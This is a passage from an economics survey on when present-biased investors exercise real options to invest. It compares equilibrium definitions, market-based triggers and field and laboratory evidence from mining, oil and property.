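All of this depends on what counts as a departure from the rule. In the test that Tan and colleagues use, let J be the value of following the rule from now on, and J_ε the value of waiting for a short time ε first. The rule is an equilibrium if investing now is never worth more than J, and if

(J_ε − J)/ε

does not stay above zero as ε shrinks. Mathematicians call this a weak equilibrium. Because the test divides by ε, it detects any gain that is at least proportional to the length of the delay.

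Huang and Nguyen-Huu compare the value of investing now with the value of continuing until the next time the rule says to invest. They define an operation that replaces any rule with a new one made up of each self's best reply to it. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this operation, meaning a rule that it leaves unchanged. A self that is indifferent keeps to the original rule.

This test is much easier to pass because it only checks the selves that the rule tells to wait. Suppose the rule is to invest whenever X is at least 1.5, and X is now 1.5. A self who waits will invest the next time X is at 1.5 or above. A random path of this kind returns to its starting level immediately, so the delay has zero length. The self therefore gains nothing by waiting and follows the rule.

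Under the fixed-point test, investing at once is therefore always an equilibrium, whatever the value of X, because each self knows that the next would invest immediately and so gains nothing by waiting. In the running example with a lump-sum payoff, a trigger passes this test if selves below it are willing to wait. Every trigger from 1 to 1.667 passes, but only 1.667 also passes the first-order test. At a trigger of 1.5, for example, the small gain from waiting a month violates the first-order test but does not affect the fixed-point test.

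Huang and Nguyen-Huu see the many equilibria as an advantage. An investor can start from any habit and improve it step by step, reaching an equilibrium that depends on the starting habit. Suppose an investor in the running example starts from the naive trigger of 1.675. A self who expects later selves to use that trigger prefers to invest at 1.659 or above. Once all selves have moved to 1.659, those below it are willing to wait, so the process stops after one round. The resulting trigger is lower than the 1.667 used by Grenadier and Wang's sophisticated investor.

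### Choosing among many equilibria

Strotz asked for the best plan among those a person will actually follow, and finding it requires a way to rank equilibria. Huang and Zhou (2018), in *Optimal Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems in Continuous Time*, call an equilibrium optimal if it is worth at least as much as every other equilibrium at every value of X. This standard is demanding because all the selves must agree.

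The benchmark's solution methods often fail under decreasing impatience. If one equilibrium calls for investment only at values where another also does, every self is at least as well off under the first. At a value where only the second calls for investment, a self who reaches that value would be willing to wait under the first, even though the wait is about to begin and the self discounts the near future steeply. An earlier self sees the same wait from further away and discounts it less steeply, so it favours waiting even more.

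Huang and Zhou prove that, if the expected highest discounted payoff is finite, the optimal equilibrium calls for investing only where every closed equilibrium does. An equilibrium is closed if its investing range includes its boundary values. In the running example with a lump sum, this leaves the highest trigger that passes, 1.667. The two definitions therefore lead to the same trigger once the investor selects the optimal equilibrium.

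In one of their examples, the project pays a fixed sum, the cost follows geometric Brownian motion, and the investor discounts hyperbolically. With no drift, a volatility of 20% and k = 0.08, the optimal rule from their formula is to invest when the cost falls to 58% of the payoff. The payoff is then 1.73 times the cost, the same ratio that the hyperbolic investor requires when the project's value is random and the cost is fixed. Investing when the cost falls to any given level between 58% and 100% of the payoff is also an equilibrium.

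An optimal equilibrium may not exist. For example, an investor wants to sell an asset, pays nothing to do so, and discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.02. If the asset has a volatility of 20% and its price grows at between about 1.6% and 2% a year, Huang and Zhou's results imply that every target price is an equilibrium and that a higher target is always better. There is therefore no best target, and never selling is worth nothing. This happens because the expected value of the highest discounted price is infinite.

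The income project lies outside their theorem because the sum the investor receives on stopping is −I, which is negative. The fixed-point test can still be applied. At λ = 0.36, where the first-order test accepts no trigger, the fixed-point test accepts every trigger up to about 0.198, including triggers below 0.073, at which the present-biased investor values the project at less than it costs. No trigger in this range is best for every self. At an income of 0.04, the current self values a trigger of 0.10 at 0.116 and a trigger of 0.198 at 0.081. At an income of 0.15, the current self prefers the higher trigger, which is worth 1.070, to the lower one, which means investing immediately and is worth 1.063.

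### Rules that leave investment to chance

When every definite plan in a game gives some player a reason to depart from it, the standard remedy in game theory is to let the players act at random, as a goalkeeper does when choosing which way to dive. *On time-inconsistent stopping problems and mixed strategy stopping times* (Christensen and Lindensjö, 2018) brought this idea into this field. Under a mixed rule, the current value of X determines the probability that the investor invests in the next short interval, rather than whether they invest.

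Tan and colleagues considered only definite rules and warned that mixed equilibria might not exist either. In *Local time pushed mixed equilibrium strategies for time-inconsistent stopping problems*, Bodnariu, Christensen and Lindensjö (2024) prove that Tan and colleagues' real-options problem has a mixed equilibrium where no definite one exists.

The rule can be calculated for the example with λ = 0.36. The investor waits at incomes below 0.182 and always invests at 0.220 or above. In between, the investor acts at random, at an average rate per year of

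(0.44p − 0.032) / (0.44 − 2p)

| Income p | Average rate of investing, per year |
| --- | --- |
| 0.182 | 0.63 |
| 0.190 | 0.86 |
| 0.200 | 1.40 |
| 0.210 | 3.02 |
| 0.220 and above | certain |

If income stayed at 0.200, the investor would wait about 8.6 months on average before investing. The rates make each self in this range indifferent between investing now and leaving the timing to chance. At an income of 0.200, the expected delay lowers the value by 0.111 under the patient half of the discount function and raises it by 0.111 under the impatient half. The two halves have equal weight, so these changes cancel, and both choices are worth 1.750.

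"Local time" in the title refers to an extra chance of investing each time income touches the lower edge of the range, 0.182. This chance is proportional to how long income lingers there. Without it, the range where the investor waits and the range where the investor acts at random would not fit together.

The mixed rule removes the conflict that ruled out the definite rules. The present self has less reason to wait because it cannot count on its successor to invest immediately, and less reason to invest now because it does not expect a long delay. However, a self that is indifferent between investing and waiting has no reason to use exactly these probabilities, which is a standard complaint about mixed strategies in other games.

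Finding a naive investor's trigger doesn't require solving for an equilibrium, because the investor solves an ordinary problem using a mistaken forecast. At λ = 0.36, Grenadier and Wang's formula gives a naive trigger of 0.275.

### The latest date that no earlier self would veto

Jin and Yang define the sophisticated investor's solution as the latest approachable investment date, without choosing a test of either kind. A date is approachable if, at every moment before it, the investor can find a later date, up to and including that one, that is at least as good as investing immediately. They prove that the solution always exists and is unique, for any preferences, in discrete or continuous time.

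Jin and Yang also give a way to find their solution. A naive investor stops at the first moment when investing now is better than investing at any later date. A more sophisticated investor knows they will never wait past that moment, so they plan only up to it. This gives a new stopping date that is the same or earlier, and the reasoning repeats. Jin and Yang prove that the sequence of dates leads to their solution when the payoff is a lump sum that is never negative and impatience is decreasing. In another example, with specially constructed preferences, the sequence does not reach the solution even after infinitely many rounds.

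For the lump-sum project in the running example, the solution among trigger rules is again 1.667. If the trigger were higher, a self just below it would do best to invest immediately.

For an income project the definition gives a less convincing answer. A present-biased self would like to commit to an income trigger that falls over time, because the discount rate it applies falls and a more patient investor accepts a lower income. So a naive investor who is still waiting always plans to invest no later than they actually will. The naive date is therefore approachable, and no later date can be. The sophisticated solution is the same as the naive one at both λ = 0.08 and λ = 0.36, because the definition lets a self compare investing now with later dates that its successors may not choose. Jin and Yang give an example in which their solution differs from the classical one.

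The table compares the definitions for the running example and for the version with λ = 0.36.

| Definition | Lump sum, λ = 0.08 | Income, λ = 0.08 | Income, λ = 0.36 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-order test, definite rules | 1.667 | 0.120 | none |
| First-order test, random rules allowed | 1.667 | 0.120 | random from 0.182, certain from 0.220 |
| Fixed-point test | any from 1 to 1.667 | any up to 0.120 | any up to 0.198 |
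| Latest approachable date | 1.667 | the naive date | the naive date |

The definitions give the same lump-sum trigger, provided the investor using the fixed-point test picks the optimal equilibrium. Their results for the income project differ, most of all where smooth pasting fails. A prediction about a present-biased owner who keeps the income therefore depends on the definition as well as the discount function.

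### Approximating the problem instead of guessing the answer

The usual method guesses a trigger rule, solves for the trigger and then checks it. Luo and Yu instead start from the increasingly frequent random opportunities to invest that gave the trigger of 1.667 earlier. Engineers and numerical analysts call this a penalty method. It is a routine way to compute values in ordinary stopping problems, and Luo and Yu establish when it is valid for investors whose plans are inconsistent over time.

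The approximate values converge on any bounded range of X, but not uniformly over all X. In the running example with monthly opportunities, having to wait for the next opportunity costs an investor 0.06 if the project is worth 10 and 0.65 if it is worth 100. The loss is small relative to X but grows without limit as X rises, so the method fails any test that requires the largest error to shrink to zero, even though the trigger converges.

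Their theorem also gives conditions under which the equations for a weak equilibrium have a solution, which earlier work had mostly shown one example at a time. It requires that the approximate problems have solutions and that their values stay bounded and vary smoothly as opportunities become more frequent. The income project at λ = 0.36 has no weak equilibrium, so it cannot meet all of these conditions. Smooth pasting can therefore still fail, but the theorem offers a way to look for an equilibrium in projects too complicated for a formula, such as one whose value tends to return to a normal level.

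In capacity models, the firm invests repeatedly rather than on a single date. It controls a quantity that can jump or creep upwards, a type of problem mathematicians call singular control. *Equilibria for Time-inconsistent Regular-singular Control Problems with Non-exponential Discount*, the 2026 study of effort and dividends, adds a second decision that the firm adjusts continuously. A firm that could vary its effort on a project while waiting to expand would face this kind of choice.

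## When do financial markets make the investor's impatience irrelevant?

The analysis so far has used the investor's own discount rate, whether 4%, 8% or a mixture. An investor who can trade in financial markets may not need that rate to decide when to invest.

Schosser's two-date project, discussed earlier, costs 100. After one rise it is worth 125, so investing now gains 25. A period later it will be worth either 156.25 or 100, and the right to invest will pay 56.25 or nothing. Suppose a share also trades at 125 and will move to the same two values, and that anyone can borrow or lend at 5% a period.

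The owner can sell the share short (borrow it, sell it, and return an identical one later) for 125, lend 95.24 of the proceeds, and keep 29.76. Next period the loan pays back 100. If the project's value has risen, the owner invests the 100, sells the project for 156.25, and uses the money to buy back the share. If it has fallen, the owner buys back the share with the 100 and abandons the project. Either way the owner owes nothing more. Even a very impatient owner prefers 29.76 today to the 25 today from investing immediately, so the owner waits to invest.

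### The trigger by replication

The same trade works in continuous time if a traded asset has the same random shocks as the project's value X. Let μ be the expected return on that asset and r the riskless interest rate. The project's value grows at a lower rate, α, and y = μ − α is its payout yield. Like the dividend yield on a share, y is the return that the holder of the right to invest gives up by not yet owning the project.

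A trader holds the right to invest, worth V(X), and sells short an amount XV′ of the asset. By Itô's lemma, the right gains ½σ²X²V″ + αXV′ a year on average, and the short position loses μXV′. The random parts cancel. What remains is a certain gain of ½σ²X²V″ − yXV′ a year on an outlay of V − XV′. A riskless position must earn r, because otherwise traders could make unlimited profits by borrowing to hold it, or by doing the reverse. Therefore

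½σ²X²V″ + (r − y)XV′ − rV = 0

This is the benchmark's equation with r in place of ρ and r − y in place of α. The same conditions at the trigger give β/(β − 1) × I, where β is the root above 1 of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − y)β = r

The investor's own discount rate does not appear in the trigger. Suppose r is 4% and the asset returns 6%, with no drift and a volatility of 20%. Then y is 6%, β is 1 + √3 = 2.73, and the value trigger is 1.58. If the project pays an income p, its market value is p/0.06, so the income trigger is 0.06 × 1.58 = 0.095. The table compares these figures with the triggers from earlier sections.

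| Investor | Lump sum, no market | Lump sum, with market | Income, no market | Income, with market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, 4% | 2.00 | 1.58 | 0.080 | 0.095 |
| Present-biased, sophisticated | 1.67 | 1.58 | 0.120 | 0.095 |
| Exponential, 8% | 1.64 | 1.58 | 0.131 | 0.095 |

At X = 1, the right is worth 0.166 in the market. The owner can sell short 0.454 of the asset, lend 0.288, and spend the remaining 0.166 at once. Any trigger other than 1.58 would give the owner less to spend. All the selves of a present-biased owner want the largest possible sum, so they agree on the trigger, even if they disagree about how fast to spend the money.

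If y is zero, the owner never invests. McDonald and Siegel compare the owner with the holder of a call option that has no expiry date, on a share that pays no dividends, who never exercises the option.

The main weakness of this argument is that it requires a tracking asset, and Henderson (2004), in *Valuing Real Options without a Perfect Spanning Asset*, finds little evidence that such assets exist for most projects. Commodities are the best case, because futures prices can closely follow the value of a mine or an oilfield. Henderson also notes that the market value is the true value of the opportunity only if the firm carries out the trades.

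### The rate that diversified owners require

The published version of McDonald and Siegel's article does not require a tracking asset, because it assumes that the option's owners are risk-averse but well diversified. Under the capital asset pricing model, such owners demand extra return only for market risk. If the stock market returns 6% a year more than the riskless rate, with a volatility of 20%, they demand a premium of 2% on a project that has the same volatility and a correlation of one third with the market, so μ is again 6%.

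The right to invest is riskier than the project. When X changes by 1%, the right changes by about β per cent, so its premium is β times as large. The owners therefore require a return on the right of

ρ = r + β(μ − r)

which is the ρ that belongs in the benchmark. Since β also depends on ρ, the two have to be solved together. Putting this ρ into the benchmark's quadratic gives the same equation as replication. In the example ρ is 4% + 2.73 × 2% = 9.5%, and the benchmark's formula then gives the trigger of 1.58 once more.

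McDonald and Siegel also let the cost of the project vary randomly. The required return is then a weighted average of the returns on two assets, one with the project's risk and one with the cost's risk. If the cost is fixed, the second asset is riskless. The weights in the example are 2.73 and −1.73, the same as for an investor who borrows $1.73 for every dollar of their own and puts it all into the first asset.

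On this account, ρ depends on the project and on market prices, so a patient owner and an impatient one use the same ρ. If the project's value tended to rise when the market fell, owners might accept a return of only 2% for bearing its risk. The right to invest would then need a return of only 1.2%, and the trigger would rise to 3.41.

### Borrowing without a tracking asset

An owner who cannot hedge the project may still be able to borrow and lend. Schosser analyses the two-date project under different combinations of risk attitude and market access. The table gives the value of waiting after one rise, when investing at once yields 25. The present-bias factor δ applies in addition to an ordinary discount factor of 0.95 a period. The figures come from Schosser's formulas, except in the last row, which applies the same preferences to a risk-neutral owner.

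| Owner | Waiting is worth, δ = 1 | Waiting is worth, δ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-neutral, can borrow and lend | 40.18 | 40.18 |
| Risk-averse, can borrow and lend | 33.63 | 33.63 |
| Any owner with a share that tracks the project | 29.76 | 29.76 |
| Risk-averse, no market | 32.81 | 20.53 |
| Risk-neutral, no market | 40.08 | 28.05 |

Present bias changes the value of waiting only when there is no financial market, and in the table the bias changes the decision only for the risk-averse owner.

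For a risk-neutral owner who can borrow and lend at 5%, waiting is worth the expected payoff discounted at 5%, or 0.75 × 56.25/1.05. An owner who wants the money sooner can borrow against the project. Schosser's proof has a gap, which he sets aside as an issue of uniqueness. A risk-neutral owner who is more impatient than the market would always gain by borrowing more, so the problem has no best solution unless something limits the loan. If that limit prevents the owner from borrowing against the project, impatience again affects the value of waiting.

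The problem has a finite solution when the owner is risk-averse. Schosser gives this owner an exponential utility function, 1 − e^(−0.02x), and uses the method from Smith's *Evaluating Income Streams* (1998). It works backwards through the decision tree, replacing each gamble with the certain sum that the owner would accept instead. An owner who learns of a loss early can spread it over more periods, so the method assumes a higher risk tolerance at earlier dates. The weights that the owner gives to different dates drop out of the valuation because they determine when the owner spends money, while the market interest rate determines what money at one date is worth at another.

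Risk aversion can still lead the owner to invest sooner. If the project's value rises by 80% instead of 25%, investing after one rise yields 80, but the risk-averse owner values waiting at only 64 and so invests immediately, with or without present bias.

The result depends on exponential utility, under which an owner's wealth does not affect the value of a gamble. Under most other utility functions wealth matters, so a present-biased owner who had already spent more, and was therefore poorer, might value the same project differently.

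Henderson studies a similar owner in continuous time, who can lend and borrow at the riskless rate and trade an asset that tracks the project imperfectly. This owner has exponential utility and no personal rate of impatience, and the cost of the project grows at the riskless rate. Suppose that rate is 4%, the project has no drift and a volatility of 20%, and the asset carries no risk premium. Henderson's formula would give a trigger of 1.50 times the cost if the asset tracked the project perfectly. For an owner who values an even chance of 0 or 1 at 0.38, the trigger is 1.47 if the correlation between the asset and the project is 0.9, and 1.38 if there is no tracking asset.

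Imperfect tracking can also lead an owner to start a project they would otherwise never start. If the project in this example grew at 4% a year, its payout yield would be zero, and an owner with a perfect tracking asset would wait forever. If the correlation were 0.9, the same owner would invest once the project was worth 3.9 times its cost. Henderson concludes that a model with perfect tracking is a poor approximation even when the correlation is high.

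### The critical value without a market

For the risk-averse owner with no market, investing at once gives a utility of 1 − e^(−0.02 × 25) = 0.393. Waiting gives δ × 0.95 × 0.75 × (1 − e^(−0.02 × 56.25)) = 0.481δ. The two are equal at δ = 0.82, the critical value mentioned earlier. Below it, present bias makes the owner invest at once instead of waiting. For the risk-neutral owner, the critical value is 0.62.

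Schosser concludes that present bias matters only under specific conditions. He considers a δ of 0.7 unrealistic because, with the ordinary factor of 0.95, it implies a discount rate of 50% over the first year. But the critical δ depends heavily on how far the project's value moves. By his formula, it is 0.74 if the value rises by 10% in a good period and 0.97 if it rises by 50%, so in the second case even a mild bias of 0.9 brings the investment forward. The small number of dates, as noted earlier, also favours his conclusion.

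Schosser's criticism of an earlier study of investment in information technology, by Khan, Khouja and Kumar (2013), is more persuasive. That study mixed market valuation with personal preferences. In the example at the start of this section, mixing the two might mean multiplying the market value of waiting, 29.76, by a δ of 0.7. The result, 20.83, makes taking the 25 at once look best, even though the owner could have had 29.76 in cash by trading.

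### Owners who cannot borrow

Grenadier and Wang assume that the entrepreneur cannot sell the right to invest and that no traded asset reproduces its payoff. They conclude that the entrepreneur will use a "private" discount rate, which reflects how the entrepreneur personally values the cash.

Schosser's cases show that these two assumptions are not enough for present bias to change the investment date. It has no effect on his risk-averse owner who can only borrow and lend, even though nobody can buy or replicate the project. Grenadier and Wang also need the owner to be short of cash, which they assume only in a footnote. The obstacles to a sale that they describe often prevent a loan too. A lender cannot seize an entrepreneur's skill, and a lender who cannot judge the project will not accept it as security. Schosser's owner must also repay the loan if the project fails. An owner who borrowed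 the full 33.63 would owe 35.31 a period later, with a one-in-four chance of receiving nothing from the project and needing other money to repay the loan.

Grenadier and Wang's property example fits these assumptions unevenly. Merchant builders put up standard buildings, so their plots should have value to other builders. Portfolio developers rely more on their own operating skill, but they own a finished building that they can mortgage. Suppose the present-biased developer in the running example could borrow 60% of the building's value on completion, at 4% interest, with no date for repaying the principal. For each unit borrowed, the current self values the future interest payments at only 0.67. Under an extension of Grenadier and Wang's formula, the loan lowers the income trigger from 0.120 to 0.081, almost the same as the exponential developer's 0.080. The calculation assumes that the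 developer never defaults. In Kijima and Tian's model, where owners can default, debt closed much less of the gap between the present-biased and exponential triggers.

The replication argument applies to a firm whose project produces a commodity with a liquid futures market, such as copper or oil. McDonald and Siegel's rate applies to a listed company with diversified shareholders, provided its managers act for them. For a private owner with savings or good credit, risk aversion should affect the investment date but impatience should not. Grenadier and Wang's model applies to a founder or small partnership with most of its wealth in one venture and no way to borrow against it. Wang, Wang and Yang (2011), in *Dynamics of Entrepreneurship under Incomplete Markets*, model entrepreneurs who face undiversifiable business risk and limited access to cash, and find that the two significantly affect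 business start-up.

Some owners could borrow but behave as if they could not. Schosser asks whether inconsistent behaviour comes from present-biased discounting or from a more basic failure to use the available markets. An owner with ample savings who builds too early to get money sooner is making a mistake, because they could have borrowed or withdrawn savings instead.

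## Do real investment decisions follow the benchmark?

Researchers can observe when a firm builds and the price of its output that day. They cannot observe the firm's trigger while it waits, and they usually cannot observe its costs or discount rate. It is therefore fairly easy to show that investors wait, harder to measure how they respond to volatility, and hardest to show that they wait for the value the benchmark predicts. Much of the best evidence comes from mining and oil, where output has a public price and firms cannot recover what they spend.

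### Copper mines in Canada

Harchaoui and Lasserre (1995), in *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*, studied 38 Canadian copper firms that made 60 major additions to capacity, nearly all in the 1960s and 1970s. In their model, a firm invests when the copper price reaches the average cost of production times the benchmark's markup, β1/(β1 − 1). They calculated the markup for each year from the drift and volatility of past copper prices and from market rates of return. Their annual estimates averaged 13.7% for volatility, 1.9% for drift and 8.3% for the risk-adjusted return. With those averages, and ignoring technical progress, the benchmark's formula gives a trigger about 67% above average cost.

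On the day a firm invests, the market price equals its trigger. In other years the researcher knows only that the firm was still waiting. Harchaoui and Lasserre used a standard statistical correction for this gap and estimated an equation of the form

ln(price at investment) = constant + a × ln(markup) + cost terms

The parameter a is 0 if firms follow the NPV rule, which ignores the markup, and 1 if they follow the benchmark. The estimate of a was clearly different from 0 in all three versions of the test, so the data reject the NPV rule. It was statistically compatible with 1 in the two versions that discount as the benchmark does, but not in the third, which values the option by replication with traded assets. Harchaoui and Lasserre call the third result inconclusive because that version assumes that a mine's value is proportional to the copper price, which their data reject. In their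 published article (2001), they use replication and report that the model satisfactorily explains both the size and the timing of investment.

The equation is weaker evidence about the level of the trigger than it seems. Because it has a free constant, firms that always invested at 80% of the correct trigger would produce the same a. The markup also depends on figures that are the same for every firm in a given year, so the 60 investments provide only about 20 different values of it. Volatility enters the equation only through the markup, so the direction of the estimated effect, in which a 10% rise in volatility raises the trigger by about 2%, comes from the model.

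### Gold mines that close and reopen

Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised*, followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. The owner of a mine pays to close it and pays again to reopen it, so there are two triggers. The gold price should fall well below the break-even level before the owner closes the mine, and rise well above that level before the owner reopens it.

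As the price of gold fell from about $470 an ounce to $330 between 1988 and 1993, the share of usable mines that owners had shut for economic reasons rose from 4% to 16%. The price then recovered until late 1995, but few mines reopened. In all, there were 86 closings and 10 reopenings for economic reasons.

Slow reactions alone don't prove that owners value the option to wait. A manager who simply disliked change would also react slowly, and Moel and Tufano acknowledge that any such reluctance can be counted in the model as a cost of closing. Their two measures of that cost, the capital spent on the mine and whether it was underground, had no detectable effect, perhaps because they measure it poorly.

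Volatility is a better test than the gold price, because a manager who recalculated NPV every year would react to the price but not to its volatility. Moel and Tufano found that higher volatility made owners of open mines more likely to keep them open and owners of closed mines less likely to reopen them, as the option model predicts. The effect on reopening was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 10 reopenings. They also found that the decision to close depended on how profitable the firm's other mines and businesses were, which does not affect the decision in the benchmark. In the version published in 2002, they still call the option model a useful description of these decisions.

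### Oil wells and expected volatility

Investors should care about future volatility, which past prices measure poorly. Options on oil futures are actively traded, and their prices reveal how much volatility traders expect. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, compared this measure with drilling in Texas. Drilling fell when expected volatility rose, by about as much as a dynamic model of the firm's investment problem predicts. The option-based measure also explained drilling better than measures based on past prices, and firms that ignored changes in volatility would have lost a significant amount of money.

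This is the strongest field evidence for the benchmark because it covers the size of the response as well as its direction. But a firm could respond correctly to changes in volatility and still start from a trigger that is somewhat too low.

Drilling has continued to respond to uncertainty in the era of hydraulic fracturing. *Uncertainty and investment* (Dossani and Elder, 2024) used weekly counts of US oil rigs since 2012 and found that greater uncertainty about the oil price significantly reduced drilling. Weekly data make it possible to separate cause from effect with weaker assumptions than the monthly data common in earlier work.

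Neighbouring firms' decisions also help explain when a firm invests. Decaire, Gilje and Taillard (2020), in *Real Option Exercise*, found them as important as volatility and the other standard variables. *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment* examines one reason, using infill wells, which a firm adds after it has secured the mineral rights and drilled a first well. A neighbour's well does not drain the firm's gas or oil, but it reveals information about the rock. A firm may therefore benefit from waiting for a neighbour to drill, even when the price is above the trigger for an investor with no neighbours.

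### When volatility brings investment forward

Marmer and Slade (2018), in *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, reached the opposite result for American copper. They collected the histories of 441 mines, 340 of which have known opening dates between 1835 and 1986, and found that greater uncertainty encouraged firms to open mines and lowered the price triggers for many of them.

They explain this with a model by Bar-Ilan and Strange in which construction takes years. In the benchmark, an investor who waits can build as soon as good news arrives. If a mine takes years to build, an investor who has not started by then misses the boom. Bad news does limited damage because the firm can abandon or postpone the mine before it opens. Volatility then raises the value of starting as well as the value of waiting, and either effect can be larger. Marmer and Slade give real examples of this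 flexibility. In early 2013, Chile's copper commission announced that several mines due to open that year would be late because the copper price had fallen.

Their evidence has to cover 150 years, since firms rarely open large mines, and they rely on imperfect proxies for some of the key variables. They also survey other studies of individual projects:

| Decision | Study, as Marmer and Slade report it | Effect of uncertainty on investment |
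| --- | --- | --- |
| Expanding oil refineries | Dunne and Mu | Negative |
| Drilling North Sea oil wells | Hurn and Wright | Negative, not significant |
| Developing oil fields | Favero, Pesaran and Sharma | Mixed in sign and significance |
| Building condominiums | Bulan, Mayer and Somerville | Negative for risk specific to the project, not significant for market risk |

Quick projects such as drilling a well tend to fit the benchmark. Long construction projects fit it less well, as expected from Bar-Ilan and Strange's model. Harchaoui and Lasserre left out construction time, so the two copper studies also differ in how volatility can affect investment in their models.

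### Choosing a trigger in the laboratory

Laboratory experimenters know the correct trigger because they set the drift, volatility and discount rate. In *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (2007, published in 2009 as *Learning to wait*), Oprea, Friedman and Anderson gave 69 students 80 investment opportunities each. The project's value started at its cost and moved up or down five times a second on a screen. A student who clicked received the value minus the cost. The opportunity could disappear at any moment with a small fixed probability, which took the place of discounting.

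In 56% of the rounds the opportunity vanished before the student invested. Students who hold out for a high value appear less often among the completed investments, so averaging only those would make students look hastier than they were. Oprea and his co-authors corrected for this with a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. The table shows how far value exceeded cost when students invested, as a percentage of cost.

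| Group | Optimal | All 80 rounds | First 20 rounds | Last 20 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 18% | 18% | 16% | 20% |
| Medium A | 49% | 32% | 26% | 37% |
| Medium B | 50% | 34% | 31% | 40% |
| High | 80% | 61% | 48% | 80% |

Students waited before investing, and they waited longer in the groups where waiting longer was optimal. In every group except the low one, they invested too early at first and improved with practice. The 80% in the last cell is less impressive than it looks, because the students' choices in that group had diverged, with some holding out for far more than the optimum and others for far less. The two medium groups were still at least a fifth below the optimum at the end.

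The design also separates the effect of volatility from that of the risk of losing the opportunity. Roughly doubling the size of each price movement should have raised the margin by 32 percentage points on average, but raised it by only 22. Raising the risk of expiry should have lowered the margin by 31 points, but lowered it by only 20. The students therefore responded in the right direction, but by only about two-thirds as much as they should have.

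These errors cost the students little. By the benchmark's formula, a student in a medium group who always invested at that group's average margin would have earned about 5% less than the maximum. The students learned from their results, waiting longer after investing too soon and less after losing an opportunity. When Oprea and colleagues simulated this learning for 300 rounds, it settled close to the optimum. Few owners of a building plot or a mine get 80 attempts, let alone 300, so the experiment is better evidence about a firm that drills wells every month than about a family that develops one site in a lifetime.

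### Early investment without present bias

Present bias over money cannot explain the early investment in this experiment, because the students received all their earnings at the end of the session, regardless of when they invested. They might still have been impatient to see the points appear, and Oprea and his co-authors did not examine quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The researchers concluded that risk aversion played a minor role at best. Inexperience is the most natural explanation, since the gap shrank with practice.

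Departures from the benchmark in the field have more possible explanations, of which competition is the most widely studied. *The Equilibrium of a Real Options Bargaining* summarises a literature in which enough rivals can push the trigger down to the NPV rule. It also notes Novy-Marx's argument that differences between firms and the cost of giving up existing assets can raise the trigger above the standard one. Risk aversion lowers the trigger of an owner who cannot hedge. An owner may also seem to depart from the benchmark only because their discount rate is higher than the researcher assumed.

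That last possibility is hard to rule out because the benchmark is sensitive to the discount rate. In Harchaoui and Lasserre's study, the average markup over cost ranged from 43% to 100% depending on how they treated risk and discounting. The present bias in the running example lowers the markup from 100% to 67%, which is well inside that range. A mining firm that invested at a 67% markup would appear to invest too early under some assumptions and too late under others.

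### Do builders who sell overbuild?

Grenadier and Wang conjecture that present-biased merchant builders overbuild and that portfolio developers are more cautious, but the little evidence they offer does not test this. On overbuilding, they cite an April 2001 *Barron's* article in which observers accused merchant builders of adding to a glut of suburban offices. They also cite evidence that individuals and private partnerships, the owners they consider most prone to present bias, hold and develop most commercial land.

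The condominium study in the table above comes closest, because developers normally sell condominiums instead of renting them out. Those developers delayed when their own project was riskier, so people who build to sell do not ignore the option to wait. But the study concerns volatility and does not compare them with developers who keep what they build.

A glut by itself is weak evidence that developers depart from the benchmark, because a developer who follows it perfectly will sometimes build just before the market falls. In the running example, we can calculate how often a building would be worth less five years after construction than it cost to build, if buyers discount rents at 4%.

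| Developer | Value when built (cost = 1) | Chance of being worth less than cost after five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential at 4%, sells or keeps | 2.00 | 9% |
| Present-biased, sells | 1.67 | 18% |
| Present-biased, keeps | 3.00 | 1% |
| Exponential at 8%, sells | 1.64 | 19% |
| Exponential at 8%, keeps | 3.28 | 1% |

A researcher with records of enough buildings could detect the difference between 18% and 1%. But the last two rows show the same pattern for a developer who is impatient but not present-biased. Merchant builders and portfolio developers also put up different kinds of building and borrow on different terms. They chose their line of business too, and impatient people may prefer to sell.

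A change of plan without any news to justify it would point to present bias specifically. A present-biased developer who intends in January to wait for a value of 1.73 will build at a lower value when the time comes, and a sophisticated one might pay for a contract that prevented this. Records of opening dates and prices don't include developers' intentions or contracts.

### How strong is present bias?

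Economists measure present bias mostly by asking people to choose between amounts of money or work on different dates. In these studies, δ is the present-bias parameter of the quasi-hyperbolic function with a fixed present, so δ = 1 means no bias.

*Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021) combined 81 estimates from 62 papers. The average δ was 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. The overall average rose to 0.87 after a correction for researchers being more likely to report results that show a bias.

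Studies that let people divide a sum between two dates, instead of choosing one date or the other, find less present bias over money. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, examined 220 such estimates from 28 articles. People were present-biased on average. The type of reward explained the most variation between studies, though its effect was weaker after correcting for selective reporting. *Working over Time* (2015), by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, measured bias over both money and work, and found a δ of about 0.97 for money and 0.89 for tedious computer tasks. Participants with more bias over work were more willing to commit themselves in advance.

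One would expect people with savings or credit to show little present bias over money, since they can spend before a payment arrives, as can an owner with access to a market. The estimates for effort may be a better guide to an entrepreneur who must do the work personally or cannot spend anything until the project pays.

The δ of 0.5 in the running example therefore implies stronger present bias than the typical estimate, and the 0.3 in Grenadier and Wang's income illustration implies stronger bias still. Schosser considered even 0.7 unrealistic. Realistic present bias can still have a considerable effect on the trigger, because the present lasts only hours or days in experiments, compared with 12.5 years on average in the running example. In the next table, the project is the same as in the running example, but a new self takes over every week on average (λ = 52).

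| δ | Lump sum, sophisticated | Lump sum, naive | Income, naive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.97 | 1.40 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| 0.87 | 1.13 | 1.50 | 6.93 |

With a δ of 0.87, the sophisticated merchant builder gives up most of the option value. To the naive portfolio developer, putting off the cost of the building until next week always seems to save 13% of it. That developer would build only when a week's rent exceeded this saving, which means a year's rent of almost seven times the cost. For the sophisticated portfolio developer, no fixed trigger is an equilibrium.

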